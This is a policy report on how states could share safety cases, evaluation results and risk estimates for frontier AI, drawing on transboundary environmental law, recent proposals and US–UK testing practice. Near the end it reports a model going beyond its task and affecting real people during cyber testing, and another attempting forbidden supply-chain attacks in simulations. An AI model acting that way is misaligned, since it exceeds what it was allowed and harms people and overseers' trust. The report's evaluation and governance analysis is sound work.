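# Exchanging safety cases and evaluation results in international assessments of frontier AI

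## What is an international assessment of a frontier AI system, and what would it contain?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether their developers sell access to them or use them only internally. An international assessment of such a system would be a set of documents on the harm it could cause in other countries. The home state (where the developer is based) would send these documents to recipient states (the countries that might be harmed) before the developer releases the model or starts using it. An assessment that one state makes in advance and shares with others in this way is called a transboundary assessment.

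International assessment comes from environmental law, where it covers projects such as power stations and refineries near a border. Some people now want states to do the same for AI, because its gravest harms would not stay in one country. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) counts two risks as "inherently transboundary": loss of human control over the most advanced systems, and the use of such systems to do harm by biological, cyber or military means. The documents in an AI assessment would be safety cases, results from dangerous-capability evaluations, and risk estimates.

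### The duty to assess before acting

The law on cross-border harm grew out of disputes over harm that had already happened. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that a Canadian smelter sent into Washington State. Later rules gave states duties before an activity that could cause such harm starts, and two texts set out how these duties work.

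The *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment* (1991) of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), usually known as the Espoo Convention, is a treaty that requires its parties to assess the environmental impact of certain activities when these are likely to do significant harm across a border. The activities include oil refineries, thermal power stations and plants that produce enriched nuclear fuel. If two countries disagree about whether such harm is likely, the one that believes itself at risk can go to a commission of inquiry, which UNECE describes as giving an opinion on the probability of a significant impact. The convention took effect in September 1997 and had 43 parties by July 2009, according to UNECE's *Guidance on notification according to the Espoo Convention*.

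Appendix II of the convention lists nine things that the assessment must contain. If a state plans a coal-fired power station upwind of its neighbour, the assessment must describe the station and its purpose. It must also describe reasonable alternatives where appropriate, such as another site or technology, and the "no-action alternative" of building nothing. It must describe the environment likely to be affected, such as the forests and towns downwind, and the possible effects, with an estimate of their significance. It must set out measures to minimise the damage, such as filters on the chimneys. It must state its predictive methods, assumptions and data, so that a reader across the border can see, for example, that the smoke forecast is based on ten years of wind records. It must also identify gaps in knowledge and uncertainties. Where appropriate, it must outline plans for monitoring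 and for analysis once the station is running. Finally, it must include a non-technical summary, with maps and graphs if these help.

The other text is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law for the United Nations. Its articles do not list the activities they cover, because the Commission thought technology would soon make any list out of date. They apply to activities with a high probability of significant harm and to those with a low probability of disastrous harm. The articles are not a treaty, and their former rapporteur recalls that the UN General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). The International Law Commission's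 status page, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015), lists no treaty based on them.

Under Article 7, a home state must base any decision to authorise a hazardous activity on an assessment of the harm the activity could do abroad. The International Law Commission left the exact contents of the assessment to national law and mentioned the Espoo list as one of the few detailed models. The company that runs the activity normally carries out the assessment, but the Commission presumes that the state will name an authority to evaluate it and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

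If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires the home state to notify the states at risk and send them the assessment and the technical information behind it. The Commission uses "technical information" to mean both raw data, such as fact sheets and statistics, and the analysis that the home state used to reach its own view. The home state must also pass on relevant data that come in later, but it need not do new research for the states at risk. It may not decide on authorisation until they have replied, and they have at most six months to do so.

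Under Article 9, if either state asks, the two must consult in good faith on measures to prevent the harm, weighing the risk against the importance of the activity and the cost of prevention. If the talks fail, the home state may go ahead without the recipient's consent, though it must still take the recipient's interests into account. A state that has received no notification but has reasonable grounds for concern can request one under Article 11 if it documents its reasons. During the consultations, it can also ask the home state to suspend the activity temporarily.

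Article 14 allows the home state to withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The Commission describes this exception as narrow. The home state must still provide as much as it can, including a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the harm. Neighbours often need the secret information about a frontier model, which is seldom true of a power station. For example, the details of a test for whether a model can help with biological weapons are sensitive for the same reason that they are informative.

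### Do these duties extend to AI?

Neither text was written with AI in mind. The Espoo activities are industrial, and the Commission limited its articles to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", mainly to exclude the effects of monetary and social policy. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk that the explosives go off by accident, because that risk follows from the nature of the materials, but not the risk that someone uses the weapons in a war. Misuse of an AI model seems closer to the use of weapons in a war, since a terrorist who follows a model's advice has made their own choice. An AI agent that malfunctions and damages a foreign power grid is closer to the accidental explosion, although a lawyer could still dispute whether running software is a physical activity in the Commission's sense.

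Several scholars argue that the duties apply to AI anyway, because the principle behind the articles is older and broader than the articles. Coco and Dias (2024), in *‘Handle with Care’*, rely on the customary no-harm principle, under which a state must take reasonable care (lawyers say "due diligence") that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm abroad. They concede that the 2001 articles cover only physical effects. But they trace the principle to early disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and they cite state practice on lost revenue and on anxiety about nuclear damage as evidence that it also covers some non-physical harm. They include impact assessments among the measures that due diligence may require for AI. At least one government, Costa Rica's, also holds that the duty applies to non-physical harm done through information technology,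 for example by disinformation campaigns. The non-profit Partnership on AI is more cautious, writing in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that states "arguably" owe a duty of care over AI agents that companies develop on their territory. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, rely instead on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm may be irreversible. They conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, which is a different duty from sending other governments an assessment.

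The objections are both legal and technical. Coco and Dias acknowledge that some lawyers doubt the no-harm principle applies outside environmental matters. Even for ordinary cyber operations, which states have discussed for much longer than AI, *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, by Coco and de Souza Dias, finds it unclear whether any specific rule requires diligence. The Just Security article adds that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm, while AI agents may act unpredictably. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, extends this objection to prior assessment in general, arguing that some harms from AI emerge only in real use, so no assessment can reliably anticipate them, and that lawyers should give more thought to compensation afterwards.

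Tran's argument shows that an assessment will miss things. Assessments of dams and reactors do too, which is why the Espoo list has an item for gaps in knowledge. A state also cannot easily plead ignorance. The Commission measures risk by what a properly informed observer would have seen, and the International Court of Justice, according to a University of Auckland commentary on its 2025 climate opinion, expects states to "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess risks. Breach is a harder problem for the proposal. According to Coco and Dias, a state violates the no-harm principle only once the harm has happened and it has failed to compensate the victim. A home state that skipped the assessment would therefore not have violated the principle if no harm followed. The court does treat environmental impact assessment as a separate duty, but it has done so in cases about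 rivers and roads. The argument for a general duty of care over AI is therefore fairly good, but the argument that existing law obliges states to exchange documents about AI models is weak. States that want such an exchange will probably have to agree on it.

### What the three components are

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as assist a biological or cyber attack. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk estimate gives the likelihood and severity of a given harm, along with the uncertainty of the estimate.

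An invented example shows how evaluation results, safety cases and risk estimates differ. A developer is about to sell access to a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Its testers try the model on twenty simulated hospital networks, and it breaks into eight. This evaluation result shows what the model can do, but it doesn't settle whether the release is dangerous, because the testers used the model without the safeguards that will apply to customers: refusals, filters that block suspicious requests, and staff who close abusive accounts. In the safety case, the developer explains why the release is acceptable despite the eight break-ins. The developer might argue that the safeguards stop nearly all attackers, and that the rest gain little uplift, meaning little extra chance of success compared with using other available tools. The risk estimate is a figure for the remaining danger,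 such as a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 that someone uses the model within a year to shut a hospital for more than a week.

Now suppose the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), which lets anyone run it without the filters. The test result is still eight out of twenty, but the safety case no longer holds and the risk estimate goes up. A government that had received only the test score could not tell the two releases apart.

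A recipient might also accept every fact in the safety case but reject its conclusion, because "safe enough" is a judgement about how much risk is worth taking. The home state gets the jobs and the tax revenue, so it may well tolerate more risk than a country that gets neither.

### How they compare with the Espoo list

Most of the nine Espoo items have some counterpart in the AI documents, but a few have none.

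| Item in Espoo Appendix II | Nearest AI material | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The activity and its purpose | Description of the model and its stated use, in the safety case | Close |
| Alternatives, including no action | None of the three components | Missing |
| The environment at risk | None of the three components | Missing |
| Possible impact and its significance | Evaluation results and risk estimate | Close in form |
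| Mitigation measures | Safeguards, with the evidence for them in the safety case | Close |
| Predictive methods, assumptions and data | Test methods, and the reasoning behind the risk estimate | Partial |
| Gaps in knowledge and uncertainties | Limits of the tests, and the range in the risk estimate | Partial |
| Monitoring and later analysis | Plans to watch for misuse after release, if the safety case relies on them | Partial |
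| Non-technical summary | None of the three components | Missing, but easy to add |

Alternatives are missing because a safety case is an argument about one system. It need not cover whether a later release, a weaker model or a restriction to vetted customers would be safer. The no-action alternative is also hard to describe, because it requires a forecast of what rivals will do. If nobody builds the power station, the air downwind stays as it was, but if one developer holds back a model, a rival in a third country may release something similar a few months later.

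The missing description of the environment is a bigger difficulty. Unlike a power station, which mainly affects places downwind, a model on the internet can reach almost every country at once. The damage it does in each depends on local conditions that the home state seldom knows, such as the age of hospital software or whether laboratories check orders for synthetic DNA. The International Law Commission described a mild form of this problem in 2001, when it said that the state at risk may know better than anybody which features of an activity could hurt it most. For AI, the recipient would probably have to write the description of the environment itself. The Commission also expected most activities to concern only a few states, and suggested that information of interest to many states could go through international organisations.

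The methods of prediction differ too. Engineers can calculate how smoke spreads from the height of a chimney and the speed of the wind, but there is no accepted method for estimating how many hospitals would close from the fact that eight networks out of twenty were broken. An AI assessment can meet the Espoo requirement by stating its assumptions, but readers will be checking judgements more than calculations.

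Timing is also a problem, because both texts assume a project with a clear start and a state that must approve it. A home state that does not license AI models has no decision to postpone while it waits for a reply, and six months is a long wait when developers often replace their best model sooner. Models also change after release. Article 6 requires a new authorisation for any major change to an activity, which for AI might mean an update that adds new abilities or the removal of a safeguard. Article 12 has the states exchange information for as long as the activity lasts, but AI has no established channel for this. When the chatbot Grok was generating sexualised deepfakes, Indonesia banned it but could not compel action elsewhere, which Just Security blamed on the lack of diplomatic channels for a rapid joint response.

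### Documents and access to the model

Sending another government an assessment is different from letting it use the model. An assessment gives officials a written account, by the developer or its home state, of tests that somebody else ran. If the government has access to the model, its own experts, for instance at an AI security institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models), can put their own questions to it. They might use an ordinary customer account or a special version with the safeguards switched off. With the most extensive access, they might hold a copy of the model's weights.

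Article 8 entitles a recipient to information but does not provide for a visit to the plant. This matters less in environmental cases, because a country can measure the sulphur in its own air once the plant is running. Similarly, a government can open an account and test a model that is already on public sale. But it cannot repeat a test that the developer ran with the safeguards off, or test a model that the developer keeps for internal use, so in those cases the documents may be its only evidence.

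Giving access is also riskier for the home state than sending documents. The home state can leave dangerous details out of a test report, but a government that can use a model without its safeguards has the dangerous capability itself, and one that holds the weights keeps it permanently. A home state could reasonably agree to send documents but refuse access. As a compromise, the recipient can write the test questions, and the home state's institute can run them and return the results. The recipient then gets answers to its own questions, though it has to trust that the institute ran the test as asked.

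## Who has proposed that states exchange this material, and what do they propose?

Since 2024, companies, researchers and international groups have proposed several ways to share evidence about frontier AI. One proposal includes safety cases, another includes test results, and a third gives foreign states some power to respond. None of them combines all three elements, as a full transboundary assessment would.

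### Disclosure to the home government

At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), sixteen AI companies accepted the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under Commitment VII, a company must tell the public how it is carrying out the other commitments, which include assessing the risks of its models before and during training. It may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. It should still share those details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

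The word "including" allows a company to share the details with foreign governments too, but "as appropriate" lets the company choose who receives what. Commitment VII also does not require a home government to pass anything on. It therefore gives a foreign state no right to get the details from the company or the company's home government.

The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight things that a company could disclose before it trains a frontier model:

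- when it expects training to begin and end;
- how much compute it expects to use (the number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP);
- what the training data contain, such as biological sequences, and how the company guards against tampering with them;
- how capable the model should become, and whether it will approach a risk threshold;
- how the company will watch for new abilities and risks during training;
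- where the data centres are, who owns them, what powers them and how much computing power they have;
- how the company protects its buildings, staff and computer systems;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

With this notice, a government's AI security institute can keep staff free for the month when training ends, and its cyber agency can help protect the data centre. The government can also check whether the items are consistent with one another. Belfield expects the burden on companies to be small, because they already hold this information.

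The list consists of forecasts and plans because there is no model to test yet. It comes early enough to satisfy the environmental principle that an assessment comes before the activity, but it could support only a provisional safety case. A recipient would need a second set of documents after training finished.

Belfield suggests publishing some of this and giving sensitive details only to trusted actors such as home governments, which want to know what companies are doing on their territory. A foreign government would need different details, mainly the expected abilities and the testing plans, because these are relevant to harm that could cross its border. It would learn little about that harm from the data centre's location and defences, which would help a hostile state to plan an attack.

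### Inspection by an international body

Other researchers would give foreign states a role through an international body. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty covering models whose training compute exceeds a set threshold. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the developer is run. An international network of AI security institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. This power is much stronger than any the International Law Commission's 2001 articles gave recipient states, because those articles let the home state go ahead if talks fail. But countries would exercise it through the network, so a country without an institute would depend on those that have one.

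Scholefield and colleagues also review earlier proposals and describe a disagreement over the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger before they intervene. This proof might come from a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety".

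The choice between them affects which documents states would need to exchange. A recipient that has to show a model is dangerous mainly needs test results, but if the developer has to show the model is safe, the recipient also needs a safety case. Putting the burden on the developer suits an exchange between states better, because the developer holds most of the evidence and a foreign government may be unable to run its own trial.

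In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield proposes an international agency that would monitor national regulators. The template is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully. The plan builds up in stages, beginning at home:

1. Before a frontier training run, the company might have to send its regulator a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. It would include the expected abilities and risks, the security arrangements and the plans for testing.
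2. Before release, the company would share its test results, and independent bodies would in time run tests of their own.
3. The regulator could then demand more tests or stronger safeguards, and might eventually decide whether to allow the release.

An International AI Agency would help align and monitor these national systems. Countries could not import the most advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified their systems.

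In this plan, the safety case and test results go to the home regulator, and other governments rely on the agency's opinion of that regulator. With the agency's certificate, they could be confident that a competent authority had examined the evidence, but they could not tell whether they would have accepted the same risk. The penalty also works only while developers need huge numbers of scarce chips. Belfield concedes that the scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed this.

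### Safety cases and mutual recognition

The closest proposal to a full exchange comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) starts from "red lines", meaning things that no AI system should do. It proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing such a line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a "high-confidence safety case" before deployment.

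The participants define this safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. It would therefore contain something close to a risk estimate. Independent auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check its claims. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it. After release, the developer would keep checking that the assumptions in the safety case still held, and could shut the model down if they did not.

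The developer must provide all this to its domestic authorities. The participants also want an international body where those authorities would agree on model registration, disclosures and "tripwires" (warning signs that call for action). States could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. The participants call for research into how states could check a developer's test results and, later, other states' claims. They ask governments to work towards "mutual recognition" of their national systems, but they do not call on a home state to send each safety case to the countries at risk.

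Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's approval without repeating the review, as when a country admits electrical goods that a foreign laboratory has certified. A transboundary assessment instead gives the recipient country the evidence and lets it reach its own conclusion. Mutual recognition saves effort between countries that trust one another's regulators and tolerate similar risks, but it is of little use to a country that doubts the home state's judgement, which wants to read the evidence itself.

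Most of the 2026 proposals nevertheless aim for mutual recognition. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), written for the ICT4Peace foundation, proposes a plan with three layers. A binding agreement would cover only extreme risks from the largest models. Voluntary cooperation would cover shared test methods, standards for documents, common formats for reporting incidents and mutual recognition of "conformity assessments", which are findings that a product meets a standard. Everything else would remain a national matter.

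Stauffacher compares this with banking after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the world economy and kept the rest of banking regulation national. The comparison supports a narrow agreement. However, the plan puts the risks that most need a shared assessment in the binding layer and the tests and documents in the voluntary one, so a developer's home state could accept the agreement and still decline to share its results. Stauffacher wants work on the voluntary layer to start at once, without waiting for a treaty. The plan also links any binding duties to support for poorer countries, such as open models and shared regional computing centres, because countries without frontier AI are unlikely to accept a deal that only protects the leaders' advantage.

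The binding layer would apply to models trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also show abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Most earlier proposals for international agreements would set lower compute thresholds, and the examples that Scholefield and colleagues give range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Stauffacher models the combined threshold on banking, where regulators use both numerical thresholds and judgement to identify critical banks. He also proposes regular reviews of the threshold, because a fixed amount of compute becomes a less reliable indicator of a model's abilities as algorithms improve. Before training a model, a developer can only forecast its abilities, so the combined threshold is easier to apply to a release than to a training run.

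### Chinese-led and United Nations proposals

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, sets out a more detailed route to mutual recognition. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Two researchers at Chinese institutions and one at Cambridge led the work, and contributors included people from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the British Standards Institution. They do not speak for the Chinese government or any other. An earlier report from the same programme, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), described a broader system centred on the United Nations.

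The 2026 plan starts from the problem that two teams can test the same model and reach different conclusions because they use different tasks or categories of risk. Countries would first compare their methods. They would then build shared benchmarks and datasets and evaluate models together, including by joint red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's weaknesses) under controlled conditions. They would only later "gradually explore" mutual recognition of the results. Testers would report a model's harmful abilities separately from the risks that remain once safeguards are in place, so that readers could tell what the safeguards contribute.

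The plan also includes records for checking whether developers keep their safety promises. Each record would state what the developer promised, who assessed the model, what the tests covered and what risks they found. It would also list the measures taken against those risks, the risks that remain and a review date. This would give a recipient much of the evidence in a safety case, but the recipient would still need the argument for why the remaining risks are acceptable.

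Progress will probably be slow. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for recognising one another's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

Similar ideas have reached the United Nations. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* recommended a single framework, with annexes for governments to negotiate, that would include a common approach to evaluating frontier models. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July, Costa Rica proposed modest first steps for countries to take before the next meeting in 2027. They would agree on terms, make their risk categories comparable and document models consistently. They would also develop evaluation methods in several languages and prepare for mutual recognition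 of testing, auditing and certification. Comparable categories and documents would help a recipient even without mutual recognition, because it could read assessments from several home states side by side.

### Assessments as a condition of entry to a market

A recipient state might also get an assessment directly from the developer. In *The Essential Convergence* (2026), the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, argues that countries which import AI have more power than they realise, because they can require risk assessments, certificates or insurance before a system operates in their markets. The group calls this "demand-side governance" and names Brazil, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea among the countries that have this power. A developer that wanted to sell in these countries would have to meet their conditions, whatever its home state required.

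Only this proposal lets the state at risk set the terms itself. The state could demand a safety case written for its own hospitals and laboratories, and refuse the model entry if the developer declined. A small country would have less influence, so the Strategic Foresight Group wants importing countries to coordinate. Even a country with a large market would not have this influence over a model that the developer uses only internally. It also could not prevent someone abroad from attacking it with a model it has banned.

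The group launched its report in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks with five parts, which Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes:

- an international accord on unacceptable uses and systems, such as AI that enables weapons of mass destruction;
- a protocol with common standards for identifying and managing extreme risks;
- an exchange for reports of incidents and near misses, which would also cover red-team findings and newly discovered vulnerabilities;
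- an insurance facility shared by several countries;
- a "two-key" rule for the most dangerous scientific models, under which both the developer and an independent overseer must approve a release.

The incident exchange comes closest to a channel for evaluation results, because red-teaming often happens before release. The insurance facility could create demand for risk estimates, since an insurer has to judge how likely a loss is before setting a price. The two-key rule gives someone outside the company a veto, but a recipient state would benefit only if it helped choose the overseer.

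The ICT4Peace Foundation (2026), which co-hosted the launch, says the compact would rest on minimum safeguards and have no central regulator. Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president, said at the launch that all countries prefer evaluation before deployment and need to explore common standards for it. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a GCSP opinion piece on the report, predicts that governments will classify some of these evaluations and that scientists will standardise others for international use. Countries could therefore agree that somebody should test models without agreeing to share the results.

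### The parts of a full exchange

An exchange of the kind that environmental law requires would need parts from several of these proposals.

| Part of the exchange | Nearest source | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to inform states at risk | International Law Commission's 2001 articles | Clear application to AI |
| Notice before training | Belfield | A foreign recipient |
| Safety case | IDAIS | A duty to send it abroad |
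| Evaluation results | World Internet Conference | A duty to share them |
| Risk estimate | IDAIS, within the safety case | An estimate for each recipient |
| Power to respond | Strategic Foresight Group | Influence over models kept out of the market |

The safety case and test results would be easier to add, because the proposals already have developers or testers produce them. The main change would be requiring the home state to pass them on. An estimate for each recipient would be new work, and the home state could not do it alone.

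### What rivals could safely share

Such a rule could also do harm, especially between rivals such as the United States and China. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write that joint safety research may make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give a partner the chance to plant a hidden flaw in software that both sides use.

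Some of these dangers apply to documents too. A safety case may have to explain how the developer trained the model to behave well, and such methods can also make a model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the developer trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. A recipient state would especially want to see the results of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that these tests involve information that matters to national security.

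They do not oppose all cooperation. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the device was simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research into verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. This conclusion supports the order of steps in the World Internet Conference's plan, in which countries compare their methods before recognising one another's results.

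Bucknall and colleagues examine the risks of cooperation in each area but leave its specific benefits for later research, so their analysis cannot establish that exchanging assessments would do more harm than good. It still shows that using one rule for all recipients would be a mistake. For example, the home state could give the details of a biological test to an ally that already shares intelligence with it, but might give a rival only the method and a broad conclusion.

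### Stopping development instead

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They reject the idea that states could manage the greatest danger from AI by regulating its development. They define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and believe it could cause human extinction if its goals conflicted with human interests. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to prevent such a conflict.

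If they are right, a safety case for such a system would be worth little, because neither its writers nor its readers would know what a sound argument looked like. A mistake might also be impossible to correct. Scher and colleagues add that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable by the standards of other industries, such as nuclear power.

They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The ban would stop most new frontier development, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times the upper limit. The coalition would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. States would still exchange information, but mainly about where AI chips are and what their owners use them for. A government can count chips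 and inspect data centres without judging whether a model is safe.

Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would give up useful technology, end the American lead in AI and risk leaking secrets during inspections. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. Until it does, companies will keep training larger models, and other countries will need some way to judge those models. Existing AI would stay in use even under the halt, so governments would still want to know whether it could help with a biological or cyber attack.

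Assessments would matter again when the halt was due to end. Scher and colleagues want it to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. To end it, the United States and China would have to agree that this point had come, and they would need evidence that both accepted.

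## What have governments shared with one another so far?

Governments have shared a good deal about how to test AI models, but they have shared their test results less often. Britain has tested American models before release, with the developers' permission. No government appears to have sent another a full risk assessment of a frontier model before its release. Most sharing has been between allies, and all of it has been voluntary.

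### Test methods

Testing methods are the easiest to share, because a guide to testing doesn't have to reveal anything about a particular model. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) had made its testing software, Inspect, open source by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Two institutes that use Inspect can run the same test in the same way without showing each other a model.

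Much of the other work on methods goes through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither China nor any Latin American country is a member.

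When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched, its members promised in a joint mission statement to share the results of their own tests "as appropriate". Like the companies' Seoul commitments, this wording lets whoever holds the information decide whether to share it, so a member that found a serious danger in a model could keep the result to itself without breaking the promise. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that the members also announced findings from their first joint testing exercise. They mainly learned how much small differences in method can change a score.

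The members adopted the current name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became the Network's coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describes the Network's work as exchanging knowledge about evaluation so that countries can agree on best practice. It contains no new commitment to share results. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how governments have been taking the word "safety" out of the titles of institutes and summits, and the new name fits that trend. The US institute, for example, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

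The Network finished its first guidance document in 2026, when members met in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes what it covers:

- how to define the aim of a test and choose suitable benchmarks;
- how to keep settings and scoring comparable between tests;
- how to improve elicitation (drawing out the best performance a model can give) by repeated attempts;
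- how to keep logs and find errors in the test itself.

The guidance is for independent testers, but an institute that follows it will also produce results that other institutes can understand more easily. A companion article from Canada's institute recommends that testers disclose a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons. Other members have no duty to follow this advice.

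### Test results

An early case of one government sharing test results with another dates from June 2024. According to Anthropic, the UK institute tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the US institute. The foreign government therefore tested the model and informed the home state, which is the reverse of how information flows in a transboundary assessment.

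Later that year the two institutes tested two models together before release. The first was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of its biological, cyber and software abilities and of its safeguards, but gave only the US results for biology. The second was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December, which they tested for biological and cyber abilities and for software and AI development.

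The governments published a summary and a longer technical report on each model. The summaries are NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. NIST is the US standards agency that housed the American institute. Each summary gives an overview and a sample of the findings in each area. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their methods in detail. An appendix contains the instructions for the automated grader that the US institute used when testing the safeguards, so another institute could copy or criticise the grading. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also suggest improvements to the British tests of software and AI development.

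These reports gave other countries the results of the two governments' tests. OpenAI mentions the tests in its own report on o1 but adds that they are "not included in this report", so a foreign government with only that document would have known that the tests took place but not what the results were. An exchange that relied on developers' documents would therefore need a rule on including governments' tests.

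The Sonnet results came out on 19 November, four weeks after the release. Unless the two institutes shared them privately, other governments saw them too late to ask for any change before the release.

### Access to models: the dispute of 2026

The UK institute depends on developers to grant it access voluntarily. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had let the institute test its model Claude Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 test runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on this in August. A government that only received documents would have had to rely on the developer to discover and disclose such behaviour.

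In June, the US government used export controls to block access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, for anyone who was not a US citizen. It later lifted the restriction.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the UK institute access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Kelly cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic initially offered the model only to a group of US organisations, and wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

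On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, and a British official confirmed it the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

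A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, noted that the White House was weighing the cyber risks of more capable models after a series of incidents.

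Some British testing continued. On 28 September the institute published results for another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before the public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attempted forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute may have received GPT-6 Astra before the White House's request.

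On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give the institute early access. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

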